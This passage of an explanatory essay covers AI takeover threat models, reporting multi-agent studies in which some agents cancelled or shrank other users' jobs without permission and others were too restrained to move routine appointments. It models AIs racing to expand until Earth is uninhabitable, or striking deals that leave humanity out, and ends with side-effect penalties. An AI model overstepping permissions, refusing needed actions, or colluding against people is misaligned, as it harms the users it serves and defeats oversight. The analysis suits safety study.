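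But a head start might let the tenth AI take 90,000 units from the others. To dissuade it, the other nine would each have to give it 10,000 units, far more than people are worth to them. The nine would want to protect their resources anyway, either by joining the race, which would make Earth uninhabitable, or by using force to stop the tenth. If force would use up 2 more units of each AI's resources than racing, they will use it out of concern for people. If it would use up 4 more, they will race, even though nine of the ten AIs would have preferred to spare people. Their slight concern for people affects the outcome only when force and racing would use up nearly the same amount.

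For a group of ten AIs to hold back from expanding, nine must notice early what the tenth is doing, agree on how to share the work of stopping it, and trust one another not to start expanding in the meantime. Greenblatt similarly expects that if at least some AIs want to expand fast, they will, unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight them.

If the AIs could bargain easily and reliably, the result could be much better. A single AI that cared about people could give each of the nine others 1 unit to hold back, and forgo 1 unit itself. It would need to value people at 10 units, a hundred-thousandth of its resources. But the AIs could cooperate without any of them asking for this. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that they might agree to split the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

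### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers have begun to test how groups of current AI agents share scarce resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents 77 situations in which several users wanted more than was available. In some runs a single agent served everyone. In others each user had a separate agent, with or without the ability to message the others.

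In one of the four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. A single agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while teams of Opus 5 agents that could communicate achieved 30 per cent. In larger teams, fewer agents did anything. Agents based on some other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, but those based on Opus 5 never did.

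The setting closest to displacement was a fully booked medical clinic. To see an urgent patient in time, the agents had to move someone with a routine appointment, and the run counted as a success only if they also found that person a new slot. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 71 per cent of the time and a single agent 83 per cent. Many runs failed because the agents were too restrained and offered the urgent patient a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic tests to 95 per cent, higher than the single agent's rate without those instructions.

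These experiments show that a group can do badly even when each agent is trying to help somebody, and that a leader or a clear rule can fix much of the problem. They are much weaker evidence about whether AIs would restrain themselves towards outsiders, because nearly everyone affected had an agent acting for them, and the agents were carrying out users' requests rather than pursuing their own goals. The remedies also relied on a designer who could give all the agents the same instructions, and the nine AIs facing the tenth have no such designer.

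Small changes can help even a group without a leader. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave each of nine agents a different number, which helped them avoid all making the same choice. With one model, groups completed an average of 7.25 out of eight jobs, compared with 6 without the numbers. This worked because the agents had no reason to want the group to fail.

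### Penalties for side effects

Developers could also try to train AIs directly to avoid side effects. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase stands on the quickest route across a room. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking vases but cannot list everything else it should leave alone.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a method called attainable utility preservation that does not need such a list. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals, which the designer can choose at random. The agent tries to maximise

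R − λ × D

where R is the reward for the task and D is the average change, up or down, in its ability to achieve the other goals, compared with doing nothing. The designer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the direct route, which breaks the vase, earns the robot 10 and a detour earns 8. Breaking the vase would change the robot's ability to achieve the other goals by 4 on average, because it could no longer do anything that required an intact vase. If λ is 1, the direct route is worth 6 and the robot takes the detour. If λ is 0.25, the direct route is worth 9 and the robot breaks the vase.

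In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested the method in simulated worlds based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. With only one randomly generated goal in the penalty, the agent avoided many side effects and completed its tasks with a modest loss in performance.

The method is still mostly a research tool, tested mainly in simple simulated worlds. AI companies try to limit their agents' side effects mainly in other ways, such as training them to follow instructions, making them ask before deleting things, and monitoring what they do.

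Such a penalty would make an agent give some consideration to a fox it did not care about, but it measures changes in the agent's own options, not harm to the fox. An AI that could easily make another fox would lose few options by killing this one, so the penalty might shrink as the AI became more capable. A large penalty would also discourage useful projects, since a new power station changes what an agent can do far more than a broken vase does. Companies competing to build the most useful AI would therefore have a reason to set λ low.
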